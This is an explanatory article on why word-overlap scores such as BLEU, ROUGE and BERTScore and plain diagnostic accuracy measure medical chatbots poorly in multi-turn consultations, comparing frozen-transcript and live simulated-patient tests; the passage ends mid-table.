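# Why accuracy scores fail to measure medical chatbots in multi-turn consultations

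## What is a clinical interview for, and how are chatbots that conduct one scored?

A clinical chatbot is an AI system that questions a patient over several turns and then gives a diagnosis or advice. Doctors call the questioning "history taking", and it covers the patient's symptoms, past illness and circumstances. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common belief that in some settings clinicians make 60–80% of their diagnoses from the history alone. A good interview also builds trust and lets patients say what they want from treatment. The two usual scores for clinical chatbots measure how closely the chatbot talks like a doctor and whether it names the right disease, but not whether it does either of these things.

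### The same patient in a clinic and in an exam

Liao, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *An Automatic Evaluation Framework for Multi-turn Medical Consultations Capabilities*, turned questions from United States medical licensing exams into consultations. In one, a 61-year-old man begins by asking what is causing his chest pain after eating. This opening problem is called the chief complaint, and on its own it does little to narrow down the cause. The doctor starts a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. Acid reflux is an obvious candidate because the pain follows meals. A narrowed coronary artery is another candidate, and the patient may die if the doctor misses it.

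The doctor might then ask about the man's family and learn that his father died of a heart attack at 62, which makes heart disease more likely. The doctor next asks whether he gets breathless when he exerts himself. He doesn't, so heart disease becomes somewhat less likely. (A yes would have been a red flag, meaning a symptom or fact that points to a dangerous condition and needs prompt action.) The doctor then asks what makes the pain better or worse. The man says large meals and spicy food bring it on, and calcium carbonate, a common antacid, relieves it. Reflux is now the most likely cause. An electrocardiogram, which traces the heart's electrical activity, comes back normal, and the doctor can reasonably treat the man for reflux and tell him which changes mean he should come back at once.

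Nearly all of those facts came out because somebody asked. A doctor who never asks what brings relief will probably never hear about the calcium carbonate. The elicited history is everything the patient has told the doctor by the end of the interview, and two doctors can elicit different histories from the same patient. In *MTDiag*, Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) start two interviews from the same three-week headache. One set of questions leads to giant cell arteritis, a serious inflammation of the arteries, and the other to a tension headache.

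Early work on automatic diagnosis measured how much such questions help. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, collected cases of four common childhood conditions from a Chinese online health forum. A conference poster on the same work by Liu, Wei and colleagues reports that a standard statistical classifier picked the right disease 59% of the time from the opening report alone, and 71% of the time when it also had the symptoms that came out in conversation.

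In the licensing exam, one paragraph describes the man with chest pain, giving his age, his father's death, the spicy food, the antacid, the absence of breathlessness and the normal electrocardiogram. Five possible causes follow. Whoever wrote the question has in effect already done the interview and decided which facts to mention. The model only has to interpret them, and language models have become very good at that. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the best score on MedQA, a standard set of these exam questions, rose from 60.2% in 2022 (OpenAI's Codex) to 94.7% in 2026. Even a fairly small 2026 model, Qwen 3.5 9B, beat the 86.1% that GPT-4 had reached in 2023.

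Those figures don't show whether the same models would have asked about antacids. Some evidence suggests that this matters. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* recast neurosurgical board questions as conversations and found that diagnostic accuracy fell.

### Two scores

Per-turn similarity measures how closely the chatbot's turn resembles the reference reply, which is what the real doctor said at that point in a recorded consultation. The most common word-based measure, BLEU, comes from machine translation and counts how many of the chatbot's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference reply. ROUGE, first used for summaries, mostly measures the reverse, which is how much of the reference reply appears in the chatbot's. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the two texts by meaning.

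Suppose the doctor in the recording said "How long have you had the pain?" and the chatbot says "How long has the pain lasted?" Four words match (how, long, the, pain), which is 67% of the chatbot's six words and 57% of the doctor's seven. The chatbot's question also contains five pairs of neighbouring words, and two of them (40%), "how long" and "the pain", occur in the doctor's. Full BLEU combines sequences of several lengths and lowers the score for replies shorter than the reference. Researchers then pool the results over thousands of turns to get one number per chatbot.

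Diagnostic accuracy is the share of consultations in which the chatbot reaches the diagnosis recorded as correct. Papers differ in how they decide whether a diagnosis matches. Liao and colleagues kept the exam's answer options, which makes marking easy. Chouayfati and colleagues compare codes from the International Classification of Diseases. Tu and colleagues had three specialists vote on whether a proposed diagnosis matched the true one. They reported "top-k" accuracy, which counts a case as correct if the right condition is among the first k on the chatbot's list, for every k from one to ten. A system's top-10 accuracy is never lower than its top-1 accuracy on the same cases, so percentages from different papers are rarely comparable without checking how each paper counted a correct diagnosis.

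Developers like both scores because a doctor, whose time is expensive, has to write the reference reply or settle the diagnosis only once. After that, a program can mark any number of chatbots against it by the same standard. Tu and colleagues are an exception because they used specialists' votes, though they also built an automatic marker whose results followed the same trends. *MedDialog* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) set aside 563,224 replies from doctors for testing, and paying physicians to read that many chatbot replies for every new model would be impractical.

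The alternatives look slow by comparison. Tu and colleagues' study of AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, covered 159 case scenarios and needed trained actors, 20 primary care physicians and three specialist raters per case. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) says free-text and multi-turn tests are difficult to run at scale because they rely on expert annotation. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes physician review as the reference standard but hard to scale.

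### Frozen transcripts and live patients

There are two ways to put a chatbot through a consultation, and the choice largely decides which score a researcher can use.

In a frozen-transcript test, the chatbot is given a recorded dialogue up to some turn and writes only the next turn. Zeng and colleagues built their test by cutting 3.4 million Chinese online consultations into pairs, each consisting of everything said so far and the doctor's next reply. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *ClinicalGPT* with a sample of 1,000 of these dialogues. They kept each dialogue only up to a random round, had the model write the next reply and scored it by BLEU and ROUGE. Their own model scored 13.9 out of 100 on single-word BLEU. The best of the three comparison models, a version of the open model BLOOM-7B fine-tuned on cross-lingual tasks, scored 12.2.

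In such a test, no patient answers the chatbot's question, and the conversation ends there whether the question was excellent or useless. The next test item gives the chatbot a different transcript, in which a human doctor has asked all the questions so far. *AutoMedic* (2025) criticizes many conversational data sets for making the model respond to a fixed history when it should be leading the dialogue.

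In a live test, what the patient says next depends on what the chatbot asks, so a person or a program has to play the patient. Medical schools have long used standardised patients, people trained to play a patient in the same way for every examinee, and Tu and colleagues hired actors of this kind. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation for Medical LLMs via Task-oriented Dialogue System*, call human patients prohibitively expensive for routine testing. Most researchers instead use a simulated patient, which is a program, usually a language model, that answers from a written case.

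*Doctorina MedBench* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a simulated consultation. Only the simulated patient has the complete case record. The chatbot sends a message, and the patient program replies based on the record and the conversation so far. This continues until the chatbot gives a final diagnosis and plan, ends the conversation or reaches a limit on turns.

A language model that has the whole case in front of it tends to reveal too much when it plays the patient. Liao and colleagues found that theirs volunteered facts the chatbot had not asked for, although the test is meant to check whether the chatbot asks for them. They therefore told the model to play a woman called Mary who talks colloquially, answers in fewer than 15 words and gives one point of information at a time. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) sets rules to keep the simulated patient truthful. The patient must give an answer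 consistent with the case note if the note contains one, say it doesn't know if the question cannot be answered from the note, and answer no if asked about a symptom the note does not mention. Liu and colleagues built the core of their simulated patient without a large language model. Their program sorts each question into one of 26 types, looks up the matching entry in a structured record and fills in a template.

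Per-turn similarity suits frozen transcripts because a live test has no reference reply. Once the chatbot asks something the recorded doctor did not, the patient's answer departs from the transcript, which no longer shows what should come next. The case still has a correct diagnosis however the conversation goes, so live tests have mostly relied on diagnostic accuracy.

### How the scores came into use

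Live testing began before language models made it popular. In 2018, Wei and colleagues tested a system on a simulated patient that could only answer true, false or not sure when the system named a symptom, so the exchange was closer to a checklist than to a conversation. A session counted as a success if the system named the right disease within 22 turns. Their trained system succeeded in 65% of sessions, compared with 6% for a system that acted at random.

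Large collections of online consultations made it possible to train chatbots for free conversation, and researchers began scoring these chatbots by word overlap. *On the Generation of Medical Dialogues for COVID-19* (2020) scored its models with three word-overlap measures, BLEU, METEOR and NIST, and added ratings from five students. The much larger MedDialog collection followed the same year and used the same measures. *Medical Dialogue Generation via Intuitive-then-Analytical Differential Diagnosis* (2024) still ranked systems by BLEU and ROUGE. Its new system scored 43.17 on single-word BLEU, compared with 42.56 for the previous best.

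Meanwhile, exam questions had become the standard evidence that a language model knew medicine. In June 2023, Wang and colleagues reported both similarity scores for conversation and the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. A few months later, Liao and colleagues combined the two approaches by turning exam questions into interviews in which a language model played the patient and the chatbot answered the original multiple-choice question at the end.

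They also measured a floor and a ceiling on the MedQA cases. GPT-3.5 answered 35.5% of the final questions correctly when it saw only the patient's opening request (the floor) and 53.5% when it saw every fact in the case (the ceiling). After interviews by four different chatbots, the same model scored between 37.3% and 40.2%. The best interviewer, a specially trained version of the open model Vicuna, closed only about a quarter of the gap between floor and ceiling. These models are long out of date, but the floor and ceiling still help interpret an accuracy figure because they show how much of it the interview could have contributed.

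Live tests have since become more elaborate. The simulated patient in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) speaks aloud, and captions describe its actions, such as wincing as it presses on its abdomen. The same project ran a randomised comparison with professional actors, and it graded its simulated consultations on history taking and red flags as well as reasoning. Such broad grading is fairly new, and *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) still described earlier work as focused on single questions or on the accuracy of the final diagnosis.

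### Two objections

Per-turn similarity penalizes chatbots for asking acceptable questions that differ from the doctor's. After the man with chest pain has spoken, a sensible doctor might ask about exertion, family history, antacids or how long the pain has been going on. The doctor in the recording asked one of these, and a chatbot that asks another loses marks. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they published their own scores, noting that many responses are valid for the same history and that a reply is not bad simply because it shares few words with the doctor's.

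Diagnostic accuracy has a different weakness, because a chatbot can reach the right answer after a bad interview. A chatbot that is told "chest pain after eating", guesses reflux and asks nothing gets the same full credit for the 61-year-old as one that checked for heart disease first. But the next man to open with the same words may have the narrowed artery, which the same guess would miss. Liao and colleagues' floor of 35.5% consists entirely of correct answers reached without an interview, some of them no doubt lucky picks from the list of options. Chouayfati and colleagues propose crediting a correct diagnosis only if the chatbot has also asked about enough of the relevant symptoms.

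## Why does similarity to a doctor's reply say little about its quality?

Scoring each turn by its similarity to the doctor's reply penalizes good questions that differ from the doctor's. It can also reward a useless question that repeats nearly all of the doctor's words. Both errors occur within a single turn, regardless of the order of the questions.

### How the three scores work

BLEU starts from a precision for single words and one each for runs of two, three and four words. For runs of n words, the precision is

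pₙ = (runs in the chatbot's reply that also occur in the reference reply) ÷ (all runs in the chatbot's reply)

Each run in the reference reply can match only once, so a chatbot gains nothing by saying "pain" ten times. The four precisions are then multiplied together, and BLEU is the fourth root of the product, times a correction for length:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the scores of short replies, because even a one-word reply has perfect single-word precision if that word appears in the reference. It equals 1 if the chatbot's reply is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the reply. Researchers normally add up the matches over a whole test set before dividing. BLEU is often zero for a single short reply, because the score is zero whenever the reply and the reference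 share no run of four words. Some papers therefore stop at single words (BLEU-1) or pairs (BLEU-2).

ROUGE divides by the size of the reference instead:

ROUGE-n = (runs of n words in the reference reply that also occur in the chatbot's reply) ÷ (all runs of n words in the reference reply)

A variant called ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Many papers report the average of these figures and the corresponding precision.

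Both scores count a synonym as a miss. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares two words with the reference and the second only one. BERTScore avoids this by turning each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word's meaning and the sentence around it. It matches each word in the reference with the most similar word in the chatbot's reply and averages the similarities to get recall, R. Matching each word in the reply with the most similar word in the reference, and averaging again, gives precision, P. The final score is 2PR ÷ (P + R).

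### Three questions for the man with chest pain

Suppose the 61-year-old man has just asked what is causing the chest pain he gets after eating. The doctor in the recorded consultation replies, "Does the pain come on when you exercise?", while three chatbots ask something else.

| Chatbot's question | Words found in the reference | Single-word precision | ROUGE-1 | Full BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
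| Does the pain come on when you eat? | 7 of 8 | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| Is it brought on by physical effort? | 1 of 7 | 14% | 13% | 0% |
| Has anyone in your family had heart trouble? | 0 of 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The highest-scoring question is the only bad one of the three. The man has already said that the pain follows meals, so his answer adds nothing, and the chatbot learns nothing about his heart. The question's BLEU score is 0.84, the fourth root of the product of its precisions (7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 1/2). The second chatbot rephrases the doctor's question and matches only the word "on". The third asks about the man's family, which would have revealed his father's fatal heart attack.

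One changed word can do more harm in advice than in a question. "You should now take aspirin" shares four of its five words with "You should not take aspirin".

BERTScore should raise the second chatbot's score, since "effort" and "exercise" are close in meaning. It can't raise the third's much, because a question about relatives differs in meaning from a question about exercise, and even a flawless measure of meaning would give it a lower score. The first chatbot would probably keep a high score, since seven of its eight words appear in almost the same sentence as before.

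### Many good replies, one recorded reply

Many replies would suit a given conversation, but the recording contains only one. Researchers who study general conversation call this the one-to-many problem. It is much smaller in translation, because the original sentence fixes what the translator has to say, while a speaker in a conversation chooses the content as well as the words.

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, illustrate this with two friends deciding what to do that evening. One suggests a film. The recorded reply declines and proposes something active, while a chatbot's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are fine, but they share no words, so the chatbot's gets a BLEU score of zero.

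They then measured how closely the scores matched people's judgments. Volunteers from a computer science department rated 100 replies from Twitter chat and 100 from a technical support forum for Ubuntu, a computer operating system. The authors compared the ratings with each score by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when a score ranks the replies exactly as people did and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. On Twitter, BLEU-2 reached 0.36, METEOR 0.19 and ROUGE 0.12. When the authors removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", BLEU-2's correlation fell to 0.20, so part of the agreement had come from words that carry little meaning. On the Ubuntu forum, no score had a correlation significantly different from zero. When the authors split the volunteers randomly into two halves, the ratings from each half correlated at about 0.95 on both sets.

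These figures date from 2016, when chatbots were small and clumsy and BERTScore did not exist, and 100 replies is a small sample. But the Ubuntu result is the more relevant one for medicine, because people on that forum were trying to find the cause of a specific problem, often in technical language.

*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that is even closer to history taking. A caller tells an emergency operator about a break-in, and the recorded operator asks when it happened. The operator could just as well have asked whether anything was stolen, whether anyone was hurt or whether the burglar was still in the house. The last two are arguably better questions than the recorded one, but they would get almost no credit if scored by their similarity to it.

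Averaging over thousands of turns cancels out some of this noise, but if a score systematically favours safe, common phrasing, more turns won't remove the bias. Gupta and colleagues scored four chatbots on all 6,740 conversation openings in their test set, along with human-written replies to the same openings. Against a single reference, the human replies scored a BLEU-2 of 5.1 out of 100. Three of the four chatbots scored higher, the best of them 6.6, even though these were 2019 chatbots, known for dull answers, and people would almost certainly have preferred the human replies.

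### Medical answers marked by experts

The largest check on medical text is *MORQA* by Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), which contains 16,041 expert judgments of answers to patients' questions. Two of its sources, on skin problems and wounds, include photographs and exist in both English and Chinese. The others are English consumer health questions and Chinese exchanges from MedDialog. Each item has one question and one answer, with no interview. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the graded answers, except for the consumer questions, where *MORQA* reuses system answers and ratings from a 2017 competition.

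The table shows how closely each automatic score agreed with the experts, measured as the average of three kinds of correlation. BLEURT is a similarity score trained on examples. The last four rows show AI judges, which are language models that grade another model's output. Their input also included the reference answers.

| Score | Skin (English) | Wounds (English) | Consumer questions (English) | Skin (Chinese) | Wounds (Chinese) | MedDialog (Chinese) |
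|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| BLEU (deltaBLEU variant) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| BLEURT | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
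| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

No value in the table is above 0.43. The word-overlap scores are mostly far below that, and their best results are in Chinese, where the way answers were judged is a reason to discount them. Practising doctors judged the English skin and wound answers and could disagree with the references. The Chinese answers were judged by one person with medical schooling but no residency, who marked whether each answer was consistent with the references, which is close to what a similarity score measures.

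BERTScore matches the large AI judges on consumer questions and beats them on MedDialog. Yim and colleagues attribute the MedDialog result to the shorter answers in the Chinese data. But on Chinese wound questions, BERTScore drops to 0.12. Someone testing a new chatbot on a new kind of question can't know in advance whether BERTScore will perform well or badly.

A second experiment compared doctors with one another. Three doctors had answered each wound question, so the researchers scored one doctor's answer against the other two, as if a chatbot had written it. They also scored GPT-4o's answers against all three.

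| English wound questions | A doctor's answer | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 |
| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.863 |

The human experts accepted nearly all of each other's answers, even though those answers had a BLEU of about 5 out of 100 against one another, which shows the one-to-many problem in medicine. GPT-4o matched or beat the doctors on every automatic score, but the human experts clearly preferred the doctors. GPT-4o had a small advantage on those scores, because its answers were compared with three references and the doctors' with two. The disagreement was larger in Chinese, where GPT-4o's ROUGE-L was more than double the doctors' (0.50 against 0.23), but the experts gave GPT-4o 0.66 and the doctors 0.975.

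The reference reply may also be a poor model to copy. One patient in the skin collection describes a condition that had lasted three months. Two months of a spray did nothing, and the skin became redder and worse after an ointment from a village clinic. The recorded answer tells the patient only to consider a plantar wart. If a chatbot writes 60 useful words about treatment and warning signs, including "consider plantar wart", its single-word precision is 3 out of 60, or 5%. Many of the recorded answers came from online forums, and Yim and colleagues thought it necessary to add two more answers per case from board-certified dermatologists. Most test sets have no such additional answers. Because an exact copy of the reference gets the perfect score, a chatbot that improves on a hurried reply scores lower than one that repeats it.

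### A higher score without a better chatbot

Developers often use these scores to decide whether training has worked. In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, on medical exchanges and compared it with the original. On 84 test exchanges, every overlap score rose. ROUGE-1 rose from 0.18 to 0.22 and METEOR from 0.10 to 0.12. BLEU rose by 549%, but only from 0.003 to 0.022 on a scale that ends at 1.

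Sun and colleagues then had GPT-4 rate both models' answers to 20 questions from 1 to 5 without being told which model wrote which. The untuned model scored slightly higher on all four criteria, including 2.80 against 2.65 for accuracy and 3.25 against 3.15 for helpfulness. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment didn't show that fine-tuning made the model worse. Fine-tuning clearly increased similarity to doctors' replies, but GPT-4, which isn't a doctor, gave ratings that showed no sign of a matching gain in quality. Sun and colleagues call this disagreement profound, which is too strong for 20 questions.

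The exchanges were also synthetic. ChatGPT wrote them from a database of diseases, each as a single question and answer, so the tuned model was learning to resemble another chatbot, not a doctor. The result is therefore weak evidence about consultations, though it does show that a model can score higher by learning a style of phrasing. A 2026 model might behave differently under the same training, but BLEU would still count its words in the same way.

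### Can the scores be repaired?

The obvious repair is to record more than one good reply. Gupta and colleagues paid online workers to write four more replies for each opening and then gave each chatbot reply the score of its closest match among the five:

score = the highest of d(reply, reference 1), d(reply, reference 2), …, d(reply, reference 5)

where d is any similarity score. Agreement with human ratings improved for every measure they tried. For BLEU-2, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.21, and for ROUGE-L from 0.07 to 0.22. The replies written by people also moved back to the top, with a BLEU-2 of 16.4 against 10.6 for the best chatbot. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five references, and it levelled off at about eight.

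Adding references fixes only half of the problem in the worked example. If a second doctor had asked, "Has anyone in your family had heart problems?", the family question would match seven of eight words and score 88%. But the useless question about eating would still score 88%, because adding a reference can never lower a score that takes the best match. Gupta and colleagues noticed that extra references raised the scores of dull replies too.

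Writing more references is also expensive. Adding four for every reply in MedDialog's test set would require people who know medicine to write more than 2.2 million. A smaller test set would be affordable, but extra references might still not make word-overlap scores reliable, since those scores did badly on MORQA's skin and wound questions, nearly all of which already had several references.

Comparing meanings instead of words is cheaper, and it usually helped in MORQA. But BERTScore's values bunch together, so Zhang and colleagues suggested rescaling them against the score for random pairs of sentences. MORQA counted a difference of less than 0.05 between the scores of two systems' answers as a tie. Under that rule, BERTScore gave the right winner or tie for only 29% of pairs on the consumer questions, compared with 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, although their correlations with the experts were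 almost the same.

The more promising idea is to show the recorded reply to a judge as an example instead of treating it as the correct answer. In *RADE*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a model to read the conversation, the reference reply and the chatbot's reply, and to predict the score a person would give each reply. The annotators who scored replies for the training data could see the reference reply and its score. On three sets of everyday conversation, the Spearman correlations with human ratings were as follows.

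| Score | Casual chat | Emotional conversations | Conversations in an assigned persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| RADE | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Some of that improvement comes from training on human ratings. A plainer model trained on the same ratings reached 0.54 on the emotional conversations, compared with BERTScore's 0.24. RADE also needs references that people have already marked, which Shi and colleagues name as its main limitation. It needn't have a huge number of them, since it still beat every rival with 800 training examples per set. But it was trained on small talk, and a medical version would need clinicians to mark the references.

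Some direct evidence suggests that the idea carries over to medicine. Yim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade the English wound answers with different numbers of references. The average correlation between its grades and the doctors' was 0.24 with no reference, 0.32 with one, 0.35 with two and 0.38 with three. On the skin questions, adding one reference raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.42, and further references lowered it slightly, perhaps because the answers in that collection vary so much. So a doctor's reply contains useful information about what a good answer looks like, but counting shared words is a bad way to extract it.

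An AI judge can be wrong even when it has a reference answer, and AI judges have biases. *Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer for Fine-Grained Alignment in LLM-Based Medical Evaluation* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often GPT-4 agreed with doctors on which of two single answers was better. They agreed on relevance to the patient's question 73–85% of the time, depending on the kind of task, but on the correctness of the medical content only 62–70% of the time. The paper's own judge, trained specially for medicine, agreed with doctors on correctness more often than GPT-4 in four of the five kinds of task, with 67–79% agreement.

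### What overlap can still detect

Word overlap works best when the content of the reply has already been decided. Some chatbots first choose an action, such as asking how long the pain has lasted, and then pass it to a separate component that puts it into words. The acceptable sentences are then few and similar, almost as in translation. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to agree better with human judgments in such cases, but said this still needed testing. The same reasoning applies to fixed wording, such as a safety warning that a hospital wants its chatbot to give verbatim.

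Developers can also use the scores to catch gross failures with little effort. If a software update makes a chatbot answer in the wrong language, cut its replies short or repeat itself, its average BLEU will probably drop suddenly, alerting the developer to a problem. Measures based on meaning can show whether a reply is roughly on the same topic as the doctor's, which is how Liu and colleagues suggested reading the ones they tested. Neither use shows which of two sensible questions is better.

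A very high similarity score can also be a sign that the answers were in the chatbot's training data. When doctors answered the same English wound questions, their replies reached a BLEU of only about 5 out of 100 against each other. If a chatbot scored 60 on those questions, its training data would be the first thing to check.

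## What does turn-by-turn scoring miss when question order is flexible?

Per-turn similarity compares each of the chatbot's questions with the one the doctor asked at the same point, so a chatbot that asks all of the doctor's questions in a different order gets a low score for a complete interview. Even a perfect measure of meaning would not fix this. It would recognise "Is it brought on by physical effort?" as the doctor's question about exercise, and it would give no credit for a useless question that shared the doctor's words, but it would still compare questions by their position in the conversation.

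### The same ten questions, shuffled

Take a recorded consultation in which the doctor asked ten questions, and a chatbot that asks exactly those ten in random order. Assume that the patient gives the same answer to a question whenever it comes. In a live test, a researcher could line up the two interviews turn by turn. The chatbot's third question has a 1 in 10 chance of being the doctor's third, and the same is true at every other position, so the expected number of matches is

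10 × 1/10 = 1

If a chatbot asked a doctor's ten questions in random order, on average only one question, or 10% of the turns, would match the doctor's turn for turn, and 37% of such interviews would contain no match. But the chatbot would have learned everything the doctor learned. If the relevant facts in the case are the doctor's ten answers, the chatbot's coverage, meaning the share of those facts it elicited, is 100%.

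In a frozen-transcript test, the same chatbot does better. At the first turn it chooses among ten questions and has a 1 in 10 chance of a match. Whatever it asks, the next test item shows the doctor's first question with its answer. Nine questions are left, so the chance is now 1 in 9. At the last turn only one question remains and the chatbot can't miss it. The expected number of matches is

1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1 = 2.93

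or 29% of the turns. About a third of that score comes from the final turn, where the chatbot had no choice to make.

A chatbot with firm preferences about question order can score lower than one that picks at random. Suppose a doctor asks ten questions and the chatbot prefers to ask them in reverse order. It starts with the doctor's tenth question, but the next test item shows the answer to the doctor's first. The chatbot still lacks the answer it wanted, so it asks the tenth question again. It repeats this at every turn and matches the doctor only on the last, which gives it a score of 10%. The results show a chatbot that asks the same question ten times, although with a real patient it would have asked once, heard the answer and moved on.

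Turn-by-turn scoring can also overrate a chatbot. A chatbot that asks the doctor's first nine questions and then repeats one of them scores 90%. If the doctor's tenth question was whether the man with chest pain gets breathless on exertion, the chatbot has missed a possible red flag, but it loses the same 10 percentage points as it would for skipping a question about his diet.

Google's *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* uses single-turn tests only as "unit tests" of narrow skills, such as telling which hand a patient has raised. It scores history taking over whole simulated conversations, because a chatbot should always find out where a patient's abdominal pain is but can ask at different turns.

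### How much an answer is worth

Information theory explains why order often matters so little. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible diagnoses. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The information gain of an answer is the amount by which it reduces the entropy.

Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, and both are equally likely. The uncertainty is 1 bit. A certain symptom occurs in 90% of people with A and 10% of people with B. If the patient has it, the probability of A rises to 90%, and the uncertainty falls to

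−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits

If the patient doesn't have it, B becomes 90% likely and the uncertainty is again 0.47 bits. Either way, the question reduces the uncertainty by 0.53 bits.

Suppose a second, weaker symptom occurs in 70% of people with A and 30% of people with B, and neither symptom makes the other more likely within the same disease. The table gives the average gain from each question.

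| | Strong symptom first | Weak symptom first |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the strong symptom | 0.531 bits | 0.456 bits |
| Gain from the weak symptom | 0.044 bits | 0.119 bits |
| Total | 0.575 bits | 0.575 bits |

The question about the weak symptom is worth nearly three times as much when it comes first, because there is more uncertainty left to remove. The total doesn't change. This is the chain rule for information. If D is the diagnosis and A₁ and A₂ are the answers, then

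I(D; A₁, A₂) = I(D; A₁) + I(D; A₂ given A₁) = I(D; A₂) + I(D; A₁ given A₂)

where I is the average information gain. The rule extends to any number of questions. A chatbot that asks the doctor's ten questions in random order therefore ends up with as much information about the diagnosis as the doctor, although the value of each question along the way may be quite different.

Counting negative information gains as zero can make the total depend on question order. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the average information gain per turn in *MedConsultBench*, a test of chatbots in online consultations. When an answer increases uncertainty, for instance by contradicting an earlier one, they count the turn as zero so as not to penalize exploration. For a patient who has the strong symptom but not the weak one, the two answers reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.73 in either order, a net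 gain of 0.27. If the chatbot asks about the weak symptom first, each answer reduces the uncertainty and the gains add up to 0.27. If it asks about the strong symptom first, the uncertainty drops to 0.47 and then rises to 0.73. The rise counts as zero, so the chatbot gets credit for 0.53 bits, about twice as much for the same two facts.

The chain rule also assumes that whoever makes the diagnosis draws the same conclusion from the same facts in any order, but language models often don't. In 2023, Liao and colleagues had a program ask for every fact in their exam cases with the question "Can you tell me about …?" The program asked from general to specific, from specific to general, or in random order, while GPT-3.5 tried to answer the exam question from the facts revealed so far. Starting with specific facts gave higher accuracy early on, because they help more than age and sex. But that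 order had the lowest accuracy at the end, when all three had supplied the same facts. Liao and colleagues attributed this to GPT-3.5's sensitivity to a fact's position in the text.

GPT-3.5 is outdated, but newer models are also sensitive to the order of evidence. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), reordering part of the evidence changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of final outcomes, depending on the model. Some outcomes changed because the model answered before seeing all the evidence. For most models, 6.2–20.6% of outcomes still changed when the model had received the same evidence in both orders. A doctor reading the same histories might be less affected by the order, so the models' sensitivity is a poor reason to lower a chatbot's score for the order of its questions.

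### What a frozen transcript hides

In a frozen test, a medical chatbot never has to work with the answers to its own questions. Such tests are also common outside medicine, and *SIT-Eval* (2026) describes their use for mathematics tutors.

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, had DeepSeek V3.2 request facts one at a time from 181 written cases that it could diagnose correctly when shown in full. Only 58.7% of its requests produced a new fact, while 25.3% asked for a fact it already had and 16.0% matched nothing in the case. Failures tended to come in runs. The next request produced a new fact 43% of the time after a repeat and 34% of the time after a request that matched nothing, although some of those cases may have had few facts left to find. A frozen transcript would have hidden all these failures, because it would have supplied the doctor's question and the patient's answer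 at the next turn.

Mistakes also accumulate in a live conversation. Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance at each turn of misunderstanding the patient in a way that spoils the rest of the interview. It would get 95% of turns right on a frozen test, which scores each turn separately. But if the misunderstandings are independent, its chance of completing ten turns without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

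Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, measured the difference using systems that help tourists find restaurants, trains and attractions. They first scored the systems or their components on single turns. Then they had complete systems talk to a simulated user with one of 1,000 goals, such as finding a Japanese restaurant in the centre, and counted how many goals each system met within 20 turns. In the table, systems in the same group differ only in the part named, except for the last two, which are separate designs.

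| Part compared | Version | Single-turn score | Whole dialogues completed |
|---|---|---|---|
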